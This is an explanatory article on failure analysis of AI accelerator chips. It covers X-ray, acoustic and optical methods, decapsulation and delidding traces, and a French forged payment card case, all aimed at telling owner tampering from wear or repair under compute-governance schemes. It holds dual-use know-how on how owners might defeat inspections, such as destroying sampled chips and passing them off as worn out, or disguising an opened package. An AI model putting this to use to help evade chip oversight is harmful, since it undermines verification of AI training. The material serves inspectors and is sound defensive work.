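# Telling deliberate chip tampering from wear-out and accidental damage by laboratory examination

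## What can have happened to a chip returned as failed

Failure analysis is laboratory work to find out how, and if possible why, an electronic component failed. Chip makers use it to correct their designs and settle warranty claims. Inspectors could also use it under proposals to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through its hardware. These proposals may require owners of AI chips to account for every chip, keep its security features intact and hand it over for inspection on request. Some of those chips will have failed, and the inspector will need to know whether wear, an accident, a repair or tampering caused the failure. Tampering here means deliberate physical interference with a chip to read, change or disable something in it.

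### An accelerator from the outside in

An AI accelerator is a processor for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. The trade uses "chip" for the whole assembly of many pieces of silicon on a circuit board. The board carries connectors, voltage regulators that feed the processor hundreds of amperes at about one volt, and usually a small flash memory with the firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls the device. A grid of solder balls, several thousand on a large part, joins the board to the package. The bottom of the package is the substrate, a small, dense circuit board of resin and copper. On most data-centre accelerators, the substrate carries an interposer, a thin sheet with still finer wiring. The interposer holds one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, with stacks of memory beside them. Each stack has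 eight, twelve or more thinned memory dies, with vertical connections running through them. Solder bumps much smaller than the balls under the package connect these levels, and a hardened resin, the underfill, surrounds the bumps and absorbs some of the mechanical strain.

The processor die lies face down in a flip-chip package, with its circuits toward the substrate and its silicon back toward the cooler. A layer of thermal material (a paste, a pad or a soft metal) carries heat from the silicon into a metal lid, and the cooler presses on the lid. Some accelerators have no lid, only a metal frame that keeps the package flat, so the cooler presses directly on the silicon. An inspector who receives a package without a lid should first find out whether it ever had one.

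The die has tens of billions of transistors in a very thin layer at the surface of the silicon. Over them lie a dozen or more layers of metal wiring, mostly copper. Insulation separates the layers, and small metal plugs called vias connect each layer to the next. The finest wires, a few tens of nanometres wide or less, are next to the transistors, and the thickest, which distribute power, are furthest away. In a flip-chip package the wiring is underneath the transistors, so examiners and attackers usually approach the transistors from the back, through the silicon, which is transparent to near-infrared light.

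The location of a fault in this structure gives some indication of whether it was deliberate. Permanent serial numbers and secret keys are usually stored in the processor die or in a separate security chip. A burnt voltage regulator may be centimetres away from this data, whereas a small pit in the back of the die may lie directly over it.

### Failure mode, mechanism and root cause

Failure analysts distinguish what a chip does wrong (the failure mode), the physical process that caused it (the failure mechanism), and the event or decision that started that process (the root cause). Suppose an accelerator starts up but diagnostic software finds one of its memory stacks missing. The missing memory is the failure mode. The laboratory cuts a cross-section through the package and finds cracks in a row of solder bumps under that stack. Silicon and resin expand by different amounts when they warm,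 so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the solder between them, and after enough cycles the solder cracks. This process, called thermal fatigue, is the failure mechanism.

The root cause is still unknown. The chip may have served for years under a load that rose and fell many times a day. A technician may have mounted the cooler unevenly. The bumps may have been weak when they left the factory. Or somebody may have heated the package to lift it off its board, weakening joints that later failed in ordinary use. Physical examination is best at identifying the mechanism, because the mechanism changes the material in ways an instrument can record. Whether somebody tampered with the chip is a question about the root cause, and part of the evidence for that is outside the chip, in service records, temperature logs and the accounts of the people who handled it.

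### The possible histories

Chips wear out with use as electric current slowly moves metal atoms along the wires, insulating layers break down under voltage, and solder joints fatigue. A manufacturing defect can look similar but cause failure much earlier. A chip with a void in a wire or a badly wetted solder bump may pass the factory's tests and then fail after weeks of heat and current, so early failure is weak evidence that the chip's owner tampered with it.

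Accidental damage comes from outside the chip. A static discharge, a faulty power supply, leaking coolant or a dropped board can destroy an accelerator immediately or damage it so that it fails months later. Heavy electrical damage can melt the structures that would have shown where it began, leaving analysts to describe a burn without knowing its cause.

Attempted repair, which the industry calls rework, is the innocent explanation most easily mistaken for an attack, because it heats, pries and scrapes many of the parts that an attacker has to get past. A technician who suspects a bad joint may heat the package until its solder melts, lift it off the board, replace the solder balls and put it back. The owner may have bought this work from an outside workshop and kept no record of it.

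An attack can ruin a chip before or after the attacker gets anything out of it, and a secret key copied from the chip remains useful after the chip stops working. A ruined die with traces of entry therefore does not show that the attack failed. Someone may instead set out to destroy the chip, which requires no precision, to get rid of its records or remove it from an inventory. Owners may also lawfully destroy retired equipment to protect their data, so proof that the damage was intentional does not establish the motive.

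The returned part may not be the chip that the owner registered. It may be an older chip with false markings, a genuine package without its processor die, or a broken chip from the same server, sent in place of a working one. Any damage can then be the result of wear or accident, even though the part is not what it is claimed to be. Some returned chips still work, because the fault lay in a connector, the board or the software, and laboratories record these as "no trouble found".

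More than one of these events can have happened to the same chip. It may have had a legitimate repair in its first year and worn out in its third, or an attacker may have burned it to hide earlier tampering. An examiner who stops after finding one event that explains the failure will miss the other.

### What an attacker might want

Rules on AI training can give people a reason to tamper with chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that firmware on AI chips should, at random moments, save a copy of the neural-network weights in the chip's memory, along with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of that copy. An inspector could later use the hash to check what the chip had been training. Someone hiding a forbidden training run would have reason to disable this logging, defeat the check that allows only firmware signed by the maker, or steal the chip's keys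 and use them to sign false logs.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) described a more elaborate arrangement in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). A separate processor checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both. An attacker might try to separate the accelerator from the supervising processor. They expected this to be easier where the supervising hardware is added to an existing accelerator than where the maker builds it in.

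Export controls create a simpler motive. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If rules require proof of each chip's location, smugglers gain by blocking or faking that proof, or by reporting a chip as dead and handing in another part in its place.

### Why inspectors would need the answer

Shavit's scheme includes inspections because remote checks are not enough. Shavit accepted the general view among hardware-security specialists that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's own protections. The inspector therefore confirms the serial number of a randomly chosen chip, reads its logs, and checks that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism. This last check depends on tampering being detectable, and Shavit wrote that most hardware attacks damage the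 chip in ways "nearly-impossible to hide" from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

Shavit gave no test results with the claim, and it covers only most attacks. Shavit's own list of dangers includes side-channel attacks, which recover keys from a chip's power use or other emissions and need not leave a mark. The claim is also about whether damage can be hidden, but a person who returns a chip as failed only needs to offer an innocent explanation for the damage. An inspector may see the damage and still be unable to tell who or what caused it.

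The arithmetic of sampling shows how much can depend on a few such chips. If a fraction *q* of an owner's chips hold incriminating records, the chance that *n* random samples all miss them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To catch at least one with probability *p*, the inspector needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

Shavit considered a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy about 4,030 Nvidia H100 accelerators for a year, or 4 percent of the chips of an owner with 100,000. If each chip in the run saved a copy every ten days on average and inspections were monthly, about 95 percent of those chips would hold a record from the past month. The share of all the owner's chips holding such a record, *q*, is therefore about 0.038, and sampling about 60 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of detection.

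On average, only two or three of those 60 samples would be incriminating chips. If the owner could destroy them after the inspector had chosen them, and pass them off as worn out, the inspector would find nothing. Destroying a chip removes the record only if the hash is stored on the chip. Shavit also allowed for a design in which the chip signs the hash and sends it to a trusted server.

Shavit briefly provides for broken chips. A directory would list the owner of every chip, and somebody would have to update it whenever a chip was resold or damaged. If one owner lost many chips, or had many "destroyed beyond recognition", the inspecting body could open an investigation. This rule would catch an owner who wrote off thousands of chips to hide a whole training run, if the number stood out from the normal failure rate. Two or three chips lost from the sample would not stand out, so the inspector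 would have to examine each one.

Inspectors could not routinely do a full failure analysis on every sampled chip. For a larger, worldwide system, Shavit estimated 232,000 samples a year and assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips annually, which leaves about two hours per chip. A full failure analysis of a complex package commonly takes days or weeks. Laboratory examination would have to be a second stage, for chips that arrive dead or look wrong in the first inspection.

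For verifying what accelerators have done, Petrie and Aarne considered a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, so that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. For promises about future use, they wanted the enclosure also to be able to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker gets through. The requirements differ because a covert attacker gives up if discovery is likely, while an overt one does not care about discovery and has to be stopped.

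Their standard for verification is defined over large numbers of chips, so an examination that sometimes errs on a single chip could still meet it if the errors were independent and the sample large enough. That standard is less demanding than Shavit's "nearly-impossible to hide" and easier to test. The self-disabling enclosure would add another possible history, because a chip might arrive dead after its own protection disabled it in response to an attack or a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne's design goals included rare false alarms, along with either regular maintenance or a tolerance for partial hardware failure. Permitted maintenance could also innocently explain signs of handling on a package.

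### Legal duties to report tampering

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the question a legal one. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs ordered the bill reported on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee's text, quoted at length in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to issue a rule that includes a duty to report. The duty would apply when a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, including when there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering.

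A later version of the measure, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, makes the duty to report optional by saying that the rule "may include" it. The amendment applies only to data-centre products outside the United States. It also gives the department no mandate to require a kill switch, so the self-disabling enclosure of the flexHEG design would have to come from another source. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the defense bill and expected to release the text within days. The bill was not yet law, and whether the duty would be compulsory or optional depended on that text.

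Both versions count efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the security mechanism as tampering. This covers more than physical interference. For example, it includes a false location signal sent by software, which may leave nothing visible under a microscope. Evidence of an attempt is enough to trigger a report, which is a lower threshold than a laboratory's. A laboratory that finds scraped resin around a die may need weeks to determine whether someone tried to tamper with the chip or repaired it clumsily.

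Both versions also allow a reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism. This is fair to owners, since most faults will presumably not come from tampering. But a repair that involves the hardware can remove the traces of an earlier intrusion or cover them with new ones, so the laboratory receives a chip that is no longer in the state in which it failed.

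## Receiving the chip and examining it without damage

Technicians can scratch a failed chip or damage it with static when they remove it from the server, pack it or test it, and that damage can later look as if it was there before. The laboratory adds the most damage, because it has to cut, grind or dissolve the package to reach the die. Texas Instruments' *Failure analysis*, which describes how the chip maker handles customer returns, puts non-destructive methods first because exposing the die destroys at least part of the package. This order also helps an inspector looking for tampering, since an intruder leaves the same kinds of marks, such as a lifted lid and scraped resin. Once the laboratory has opened the package, only earlier pictures can show which marks were already there.

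### Receipt and custody

Before opening the parcel, the examiner photographs the box and its seals and checks the seal numbers against the list the inspector made on site. The examiner photographs each layer of packing while removing it, then photographs the item from every side, with a scale, before anybody cleans it. Dust, dried coolant and flux (a chemical that helps solder flow) can show where a board has been and whether somebody has soldered it, and one wipe with alcohol removes them.

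The custody record lists everyone who has held the item, when and where they held it, and what they did to it. This narrows the period in which an unexplained mark could have arisen. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes a related weakness: most chip inspection happens before the chip is used, so somebody can alter or exchange the chip after it has passed. For a failed chip, the risky period runs from the failure until the inspector seals it. If the chip spent three weeks in an open drawer at the data centre, careful handling afterwards cannot show what happened to it during that time.

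Packing can also damage a chip. In *Eliminating the Top Causes of Customer-Attributable Integrated Circuit Failures*, Olney (2013) of the chip maker Analog Devices advised keeping bubble wrap and other insulating plastic away from unprotected chips, because chips that pick up charge can discharge when they touch metal. A discharge through a whole circuit board can be severe enough that the damage resembles that from a faulty power supply. The inspector therefore needs static-safe bags on site. Taking the whole board is also better than letting the owner remove the accelerator, because removal takes heat and force and leaves the same traces as a repair.

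### Identity and records

An accelerator is usually identified by an entry in the owner's inventory, a sticker on the board, markings on the package, and serial numbers stored electronically. The examiner records all of them and checks whether they agree. Printed markings are weak evidence on their own because, as Olney described, counterfeiters grind off the original marking and engrave a new one with a laser. An electronic serial number is harder to change, but it may be unreadable if the chip is dead. The examiner can sometimes identify the chip instead by its electrical fingerprint, a set of measured characteristics particular to that piece of silicon, if somebody recorded it when the chip was new.

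Texas Instruments asks customers who return a part to describe its earlier handling, the history and rate of failures at the site, the conditions in which it failed, and the symptoms. All of this is useful to an inspector. For example, if eleven neighbouring accelerators died in the same hour, a power or cooling accident becomes much more likely. Temperature logs, counts of corrected memory errors and repair invoices also help. A gradual rise in memory errors over several months is more consistent with wear than with a sudden intrusion.

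A customer who returns a part to its maker normally wants to know why it failed, but an owner under inspection may not. The inspector should therefore try to obtain outside workshops' invoices and the maker's warranty records, which are harder to falsify than records from the owner's own servers. It also helps to get the owner's account in writing before the laboratory reports anything, because an owner who has declared that the board was never repaired cannot easily explain fresh solder as an old repair.

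The file should also include the chip's purchase history. Olney reported that buying from unauthorised sellers was the leading cause of the integrated-circuit failures that makers attribute to customers. Many such parts come from scrapped boards, and rough removal can leave a small crack in the die. The crack spreads during later use until it cuts a wire and the chip suddenly fails. A second-hand accelerator may therefore show signs of heating and prying from before its present owner bought it.

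### Reproducing the fault

The examiner next tries to reproduce the failure the owner reported. Texas Instruments does this before further analysis because a match between the reported and measured faults gives confidence in later findings. Without that match, analysts may explain a defect that had nothing to do with the failure.

The electrical test least likely to damage a chip is a curve trace. An instrument applies a small voltage between two contacts while limiting the current, and plots the current against the voltage. Protective diodes behind an intact contact usually give a bent curve. A short circuit gives a straight line, and a broken connection gives no current.

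Texas Instruments used this test on a small chip that had come back from the field unable to start. The outside, the X-ray image and the acoustic scan all looked normal. The analysts overlaid the chip's curve trace on that of a sound unit and found a short between one pin and ground. They then opened the package and saw electrically induced physical damage (EIPD) on the die, meaning visible electrical or thermal damage whose cause is not yet known. A chip can therefore look normal under every non-destructive imaging method and still have a burnt die.

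Curve tracing is less sensitive on an accelerator because a large share of the chip's thousands of contacts connect in parallel to the same few power supplies. A leak of one milliamp is obvious on a signal contact, but a healthy processor of this size may leak amperes from its main supply, which would hide an extra milliamp there.

Switching on the whole device gives more information but is riskier, because it can enlarge a burn, overwrite logs, or trigger a protection circuit that erases keys. If the firmware is stored in a separate flash memory, the examiner can first copy that memory without starting the processor. The examiner can then raise the supply voltage slowly, with a low current limit.

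A thermal camera may locate current flowing where it should not. Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, compared a failed Apple A12 phone processor with a working one. They used lock-in thermography, switching a voltage on and off at a fixed rate and keeping only the part of the infrared signal that changed at that rate. This allowed them to detect temperature changes of about ten millionths of a degree. The failed processor had a hot spot at the corner of a small passive component on the underside of the package, and the working one had none.

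They then mapped the magnetic field above the current with a diamond sensor made by their employer. In the working unit the current divided between two paths, while in the failed one it ran along a single path to the hot spot. X-ray tomography showed a crack there that connected power to ground. The four methods agreed on the location and the mechanism, but none dated the crack, so a fall, a manufacturing flaw or rough removal could have caused it.

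The work also did more damage than the word "non-destructive" suggests. To connect their instruments, Bisgin and colleagues had to desolder both processors from their boards and rewire them, and they polished the back of the working one. That is acceptable for locating a short, but in a tampering inspection it would destroy the solder joints, which are among the best evidence that a chip was previously removed.

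### Chips that pass the tests

According to Olney, "no trouble found" (NTF) is the largest single category of customer returns for most chip makers. One common reason is that technicians narrow a board's fault to a handful of suspect components, then remove and return them all, so most of the returned components are sound. In other cases the chip is good but the customer's circuit uses it wrongly.

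An NTF result is therefore weak evidence against an owner, since honest customers often make such returns. Olney gave no percentage, and makers' figures may not apply to AI chips under inspection, because makers generally do not know what share of failed parts customers return, whereas a governance scheme might require owners to hand over every failed chip.

An NTF result is equally weak evidence in the owner's favour. The test program checks whether the chip works, and someone who copied a key or altered the firmware may have left it working. The test can also miss a real fault. A cracked solder joint may conduct at room temperature and open only when the package heats up and bends, so the laboratory should repeat the test at the temperature and load at which the owner saw the failure.

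A working chip is in some ways more useful to the inspector than a dead one, because the laboratory can read its serial number and logs, check the signature on its firmware and watch how it behaves. A working chip that its owner wrote off as dead no longer appears on the books, so it is available for undeclared use. One such chip proves little, but an unusual number from one owner would justify a closer look, as would an unusual number of chips reported destroyed.

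### Optical inspection

The examiner inspects the outside of the chip early because this is inexpensive and changes nothing. The inspection starts under a low-power stereo microscope, with higher magnification for anything that looks odd. Lighting matters as much as magnification. In dark-field microscopy, light comes from the side, so smooth surfaces stay dark while edges and particles appear bright. *Advanced 3D Imaging Approach to TSV/TGV Metrology and Inspection* (2025) describes dark-field microscopy as efficient for small defects such as cracks and particles. The wavelength of light limits the finest visible detail to roughly a third of a micrometre.

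On an accelerator, visual inspection shows the markings, the edge of the lid and its adhesive, the outermost solder joints and any residue between them. The package hides the inner rows of solder balls, and the circuits face down, out of view. If the package has no lid, a near-infrared camera can image the circuits through the bare silicon back of the die, as long as the surface is smooth enough. Scratches and disturbed adhesive need careful interpretation because technicians also remove coolers for ordinary maintenance.

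### X-ray and tomography

An X-ray image shows how much radiation passes through each part of the chip. A layer of thickness *t* lets through a fraction e^(−*μt*), where *μ* depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. Dense metals have a high *μ*, while silicon and resin have a low one. At 60 kiloelectronvolts, a copper wire 10 micrometres (µm) thick removes about 1.4 percent of the beam, whereas a pit 10 µm deep in the silicon changes the intensity by less than 0.1 percent. X-rays are therefore good for finding an added wire, a missing solder ball or an exchanged memory stack, but poor for finding where somebody has thinned or drilled the die. A copper lid 2 millimetres thick stops about 94 percent of the beam at this energy. Examiners can use higher-energy X-rays to get through the lid, but the image then has less contrast.

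A single X-ray image shows all the layers of a package on top of each other. Computed tomography separates them by turning the package in small steps, recording an image at each step, and calculating the three-dimensional structure from those images. NVIDIA reported that its failure-analysis laboratory used graphics processors to cut the processing time for a three-dimensional X-ray from twelve hours to five minutes.

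Resolution remains a problem in large packages. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) scanned an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older data-centre accelerator with its processor and memory on a shared interposer, at resolutions of 1.28 µm and 0.7 µm. Even the finer scan did not resolve the interposer's thin wiring layers. The large solder bumps also caused beam hardening. Metal absorbs the weaker X-rays first, so the radiation that emerges is more penetrating than the calculation assumes, and false streaks and shadows appear around the bump. These could hide a crack or an added connection beside it.

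Yahyaei and colleagues recommended that a feature be two or three times larger than the resolution to be seen clearly, and noted that a defect is usually a fraction of the size of the part it is in. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, an examiner can interpret details of about 2 µm with some confidence, but the finest wires on the die are dozens of times narrower than that.

The size of the package makes matters worse because the X-ray source has to stand far enough away for the package to turn. A real source is a small spot, so every edge casts a blurred shadow. Measured at the package, the width of the blur is

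*b* = *s*(1 − 1/*M*),

where *s* is the width of the spot and *M* is the magnification, the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to package. Yahyaei and colleagues also simulated a factory inspection with a 10 µm spot, 15 centimetres from source to package and 35 from package to detector. *M* is then 3.3 and the blur is 7 µm, which matches the resolution they gave. They chose a long distance on purpose to show the problem, and laboratory instruments do better. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021), for example, used a ZEISS microscope designed to keep its resolution when a large sample keeps the source at a distance.

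Even a good instrument can scan only a small area in fine detail. A four-megapixel detector is about 2,000 pixels wide. At 0.7 µm per pixel, one scan covers an area 1.4 millimetres across, so a package 50 millimetres square would need about 1,300 scans. The examiner therefore has to scan the whole package coarsely, then choose a few places to scan closely, guided by the electrical fault, the thermal image or the location of the security circuits. The examiner can miss an alteration elsewhere because nobody scanned that area closely.

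*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial tomography tools typically have a resolution of 300 nanometres to 1 µm. The industry still lacks a good way to image below 500 nanometres quickly and without damaging the chip. A few research facilities can do nanometre X-ray imaging, which belongs to the work of comparing a chip with its design.

X-rays can also do some damage. Bisgin and colleagues left tomography until last and classed it as destructive because of the radiation. A long scan can disturb the charges that store data in flash memory, possibly including the logs the inspector wants. But a quick X-ray before the chip is switched on can reveal a loose metal splinter or an added wire that the current would burn away. In its return report, Texas Instruments placed the X-ray before the electrical test. For a governed chip, a sensible compromise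 is to copy the flash memory first, then take a short, low-dose image, then apply power, and run the long tomography scans last, recording the dose.

### Acoustic microscopy

A scanning acoustic microscope finds gaps that X-rays cannot see. As *Reliability studies of electronic components for the operation at cryogenic temperature* (2019) explains, it focuses ultrasound on one small spot after another and listens for echoes. The delay of an echo gives the depth of the boundary that caused it, and its strength depends on the materials on either side. For a wave that meets a flat boundary head on, the reflected fraction of the amplitude is

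*R* = (*Z*₂ − *Z*₁) / (*Z*₂ + *Z*₁),

where *Z*, the acoustic impedance, is the density of a material multiplied by the speed of sound in it. Silicon has a value of about 20 million units, water 1.5 million and air about 400. A boundary between silicon and air therefore reflects practically everything, with the wave inverted, while sound silicon-to-resin contact lets a good part of the wave through. This makes the method very sensitive to delamination, the separation of layers that should stick together, even when the gap is far too thin to show on an X-ray.

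The same property makes water necessary, because very little sound would pass from air into the package. Water can wash away residue and seep into a package that someone has already opened. The examiner should photograph and sample any residue before immersion, and dry the package thoroughly before anyone heats it, because trapped moisture can expand and crack it.

Higher-frequency ultrasound shows finer detail but penetrates less. Its wavelength in silicon is about 280 µm at 30 megahertz and about 37 µm at 230 megahertz. Cuberes (2019) reports in *Mechanical-Diode based Ultrasonic Atomic Force Microscopies* that penetration is only a few micrometres at gigahertz frequencies. An examiner has to choose a frequency low enough to reach the layer of interest, which means a blurrier image on a thick package.

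Acoustic microscopy works poorly on large multi-die packages. The sound must pass through the lid and the thermal material before it reaches the silicon, and any air bubble in its path hides everything below. *Scanning acoustic microscopy characterization of cold sprayed coatings deposited on grooved substrates* (2024) found a similar effect in sprayed metal coatings, where internal pores weakened the echoes from deeper down. In a memory stack, the echoes from a dozen thin dies arrive so close together that they overlap. A vertical crack, parallel to the sound, may return almost no echo.

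Moisture, years of heating and cooling, a repair, or an attempt to lift the die can all separate the same two layers, so a gap alone does not establish its cause. The gap's shape and position are more informative, for instance if it starts at one corner where the lid also has a dent.

### Reference units and divided samples

Almost every step so far involves comparison with a reference unit, a chip of the same type and revision known to be sound. One reference unit is seldom enough, because manufacturers change their suppliers of memory, resin and solder during production, and an unfamiliar feature may come from another batch. If a fraction *f* of sound chips have the feature, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reference units all lack it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With five units and a feature present in 20 percent of sound chips, the chance is 33 percent. A laboratory that called the feature foreign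 because all five units lacked it would often be wrong.

A new comparison chip from the factory shows how the package was built, but one that served in the same rack for the same three years as the chip under examination is a better guide to the effects of heat and maintenance. The source of the comparison chips also matters, because the owner could supply altered ones, chips bought on the open market could be refurbished, and the manufacturer may be reluctant to expose a weakness in its product. Chips drawn at random from several sources, with both sides watching, are harder to dispute.

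Parties that distrust each other often divide a sample so that each can test its own part, as sports authorities do with urine. Dividing a batch of failed chips can produce conflicting results because each chip has its own history, whereas a urine sample is the same throughout. Suppose an owner returns ten failed accelerators, one of which has been opened. If the inspector's laboratory and the owner's laboratory each examine five, only one of them can find the opened chip, and their findings will differ even if both report honestly.

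It is safer to start by examining every chip without damaging it, with both parties present, and to give each party a full copy of the raw images and measurements. The parties can then agree which chips to open and where to cut, and keep some of the material under both their seals. Reprocessing the data can settle a dispute about an image, but a second laboratory cannot repeat a cut.

### The French payment cards

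In a criminal case from France, the whole sequence was applied to a small object. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015), in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, described about 40 forged payment cards that surfaced in 2011. Each held two chips wired together, one cut from a stolen card and one added to intercept its communication with the shop's terminal. The gang exploited a published weakness. The terminal relied on the card to check the customer's PIN, and the added chip always reported that the PIN was correct. Géraud (2017), in *Advances in Public-Key Cryptology and Computer Exploitation*, reprinted the full account, which gives losses of just under €600,000 over 7,000 transactions.

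The examiners worked under a court order that limited what they could do to the card. The Hacker News (2015) reported that they could not do a full tear-down or any test that would alter the data. That was true of the earlier stages, but Ferradi, in slides also titled *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, recorded that after finishing every other experiment they asked the judge for permission to open the card, and the judge agreed. Both Ferradi and Géraud show the card opened at the end.

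The plastic behind the chip had warped, as it does when somebody heats a card to soften the glue, and there were traces of glue around the contacts. These signs alone might have come from a clumsy repair. But the contact plate also carried the word "FUN", the name of a programmable card popular with hobbyists, and the card was too thick in places.

The examiners then X-rayed the forgery and an unmodified FUN card for comparison. The forgery had a second chip module underneath, with wires and solder joints that the unmodified card lacked. They tried to read the program in the added chip, but the forger had locked it. They skipped another test that might have identified the chip, because it used commands that write to the memory and could have destroyed evidence.

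Because the card still worked, the examiners could monitor the data it exchanged with a terminal. The account number, expiry date and name the card sent differed from those embossed on the plastic, and it accepted any PIN. If the added chip was relaying messages to the stolen one, each message should appear twice in the card's power consumption. When the terminal sent the seven bytes that select a payment application, seven matching pulses followed as the added chip repeated the bytes to the stolen chip. No repetition appeared when the terminal sent a PIN, because the added chip replied by itself.

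Opening the card confirmed the wiring and exposed a scratched copper track on the line between the two chips. Such a scratch is ambiguous, but the forger told the police that it was there to hinder forensic examination and to keep terminals from monitoring the line.

The report was sufficient for the court to convict. It was decisive because the card's structure matched its behaviour. Wear or repair could explain some of the marks, but neither adds a second chip that accepts every PIN and passes other messages on to a chip in another person's name. The examiners had also worked out the relay before they opened the card, so opening it tested their explanation.

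A dead accelerator would offer much less evidence than the forged card. It has no communication to record and no working power trace, and somebody who opened it only to read a key may have added nothing that an X-ray would show. The time required is also a concern. Ferradi put the examination of the forged card at three months of full-time work. An NVIDIA manager said the company's laboratory can explain what went wrong with a returned board in a few days, with full knowledge of the design and a customer who wants the answer.

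## Telling an opened package from repair and rough handling

An accelerator board carries two kinds of package, and signs of opening mean different things on each. The firmware memory and any separate security chip are often small moulded chips, in which thin bond wires connect the die to its contacts and black resin encloses everything. Technicians replace the whole chip if they suspect it is faulty, so maintaining a board doesn't require opening one. The processor is a flip-chip, and on many accelerators changing the thermal paste exposes the back of its die.

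### Traces of opening a moulded chip

Failure analysts and attackers use the same few methods of decapsulation, the removal of package material to expose the die. Hot concentrated acid dissolves the resin above the die and leaves a pit. Nitric acid attacks copper bond wires but hardly affects gold ones, so copper wires in an opened chip may be thinner than those in a reference unit. The aluminium pads under the wires resist the concentrated acid but corrode once water dilutes it, and the damage may appear only months later.

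Plasma, an electrically excited gas, can burn away the resin and leave the glass particles mixed into it as a pale powder. A laser vaporises the resin in passes, leaving evenly spaced grooves and charred edges. Grinding leaves straight or curved tool marks. To make the chip look whole again, somebody has to fill the pit with new resin, which usually differs from the old in colour, glass content or infrared spectrum (the pattern of wavelengths it absorbs).

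Several of these traces also occur in unopened chips. Olney described a counterfeit chip that failed after months of use with a corroded die. Counterfeiters had cleaned its pins with acid to make it look new and had not rinsed them fully. Moisture from the air carried the residue through a gap between the resin and the metal frame, then along a bond wire to the pad, where it corroded the metal. An examiner who saw only the die might have concluded that somebody had decapsulated the chip with acid. The path of the corrosion and the resin above the die are better evidence, because decapsulation removes that resin, whereas residue that enters at the pins leaves it undisturbed and forms a trail inward from the pins.

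Melted wires are similarly ambiguous. Counterfeiters often grind a package thinner to remove its markings and do not know how deep the wires lie, so the laser they use to mark it sometimes partly melts the wires. Wires can also break without any tool reaching them. In one of Olney's cases, a customer stored a chip in damp conditions before soldering it. The resin separated from the metal base under the die, and the movement snapped the gold wires at their necks. In another case, the cooling fan of an audio amplifier failed, and the overheated chip developed a gap above the die and broken connections at its pads.

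Opening a package in the laboratory can also break wires. One connection in the amplifier chip, already weakened by heat, came off completely while the analysts were decapsulating the chip. Without earlier images, an examiner could not tell when it separated. An X-ray taken before opening records the position of each wire, although it may miss a hairline break.

Ordinary board repair does not produce a refilled pit directly over the die of a security chip, so such a pit is much stronger evidence of deliberate entry than corrosion or a broken wire. The examiner should inspect these small chips even when the processor is obviously the part that failed, because an attacker may have wanted the keys or firmware they hold.

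### Why flip-chip accelerators are harder to judge

According to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, makers now usually package high-power AI chips without a lid, with only a stiffening ring around the edge. Anyone with a screwdriver can therefore reach the back of the die in minutes, and owners do so to replace dried paste, fit liquid cooling or move a board to another server.

Fresh thermal paste on a lidless accelerator is very weak evidence of tampering. Scratches on the silicon are only slightly stronger evidence, because an exposed die can be scratched or chipped at the edges during assembly, testing and transport, before the first owner receives it. Scraping off old paste adds more scratches. These tend to be shallow and to run in several directions, and they often continue onto the ring or the resin beside the die.

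The parts around the die are also easy to damage. AMD's *Lidless Flip-Chip Packages* notes that small capacitors can surround the die, that they are only slightly shorter than it, and that conductive material must not touch them. A technician can short-circuit them by spreading electrically conductive thermal compound past the edge of the die, or knock one off by cleaning with a metal scraper. Careless cleaning can therefore explain a missing capacitor and a gouge in the resin just as well as prying at the package can.

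Removing a lid (delidding) takes more effort, because someone has to cut the adhesive around its edge and, if soft metal joins the lid to the die, melt that metal too. This can leave blade marks in the old adhesive, a dented corner or scraped resin. Putting the lid back adds new adhesive and new thermal material. People also delid chips for lawful reasons. Computer enthusiasts delid processors to make them run cooler, and a workshop might do the same to an accelerator that overheats because its original thermal layer has failed. But delidding is not routine maintenance, and an owner should be able to say who did it and why.

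An uneven layer of thermal material proves little by itself, because the layer can become uneven without anyone lifting the lid. *The Evolution of the Lid*, SEMICON Taiwan's announcement of an industry talk, describes how single-piece lids warp AI chips during heating and cooling, so that the thermal layer varies in thickness and covers the die poorly. The examiner should therefore compare the composition of the thermal material with that in reference units.

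Replaced thermal material can also help to date the opening, because it changes the temperature of the die. If heat flows evenly through a layer, the temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *Pt* / (*kA*),

where *P* is the power, *t* the thickness of the layer, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* the area of the die. Take a die of 8 square centimetres that gives off 600 watts through a layer 0.1 millimetres thick. A soft metal with a conductivity of 80 watts per metre-kelvin adds about 1 °C, and a paste with a conductivity of 5 adds 15 °C. A workshop that replaced the metal with paste would therefore leave a step of about 14 °C in the temperature log, at the same power and coolant temperature. Refitting the cooler badly can produce a similar step, so the log gives a date to investigate and the material under the lid has to confirm it.

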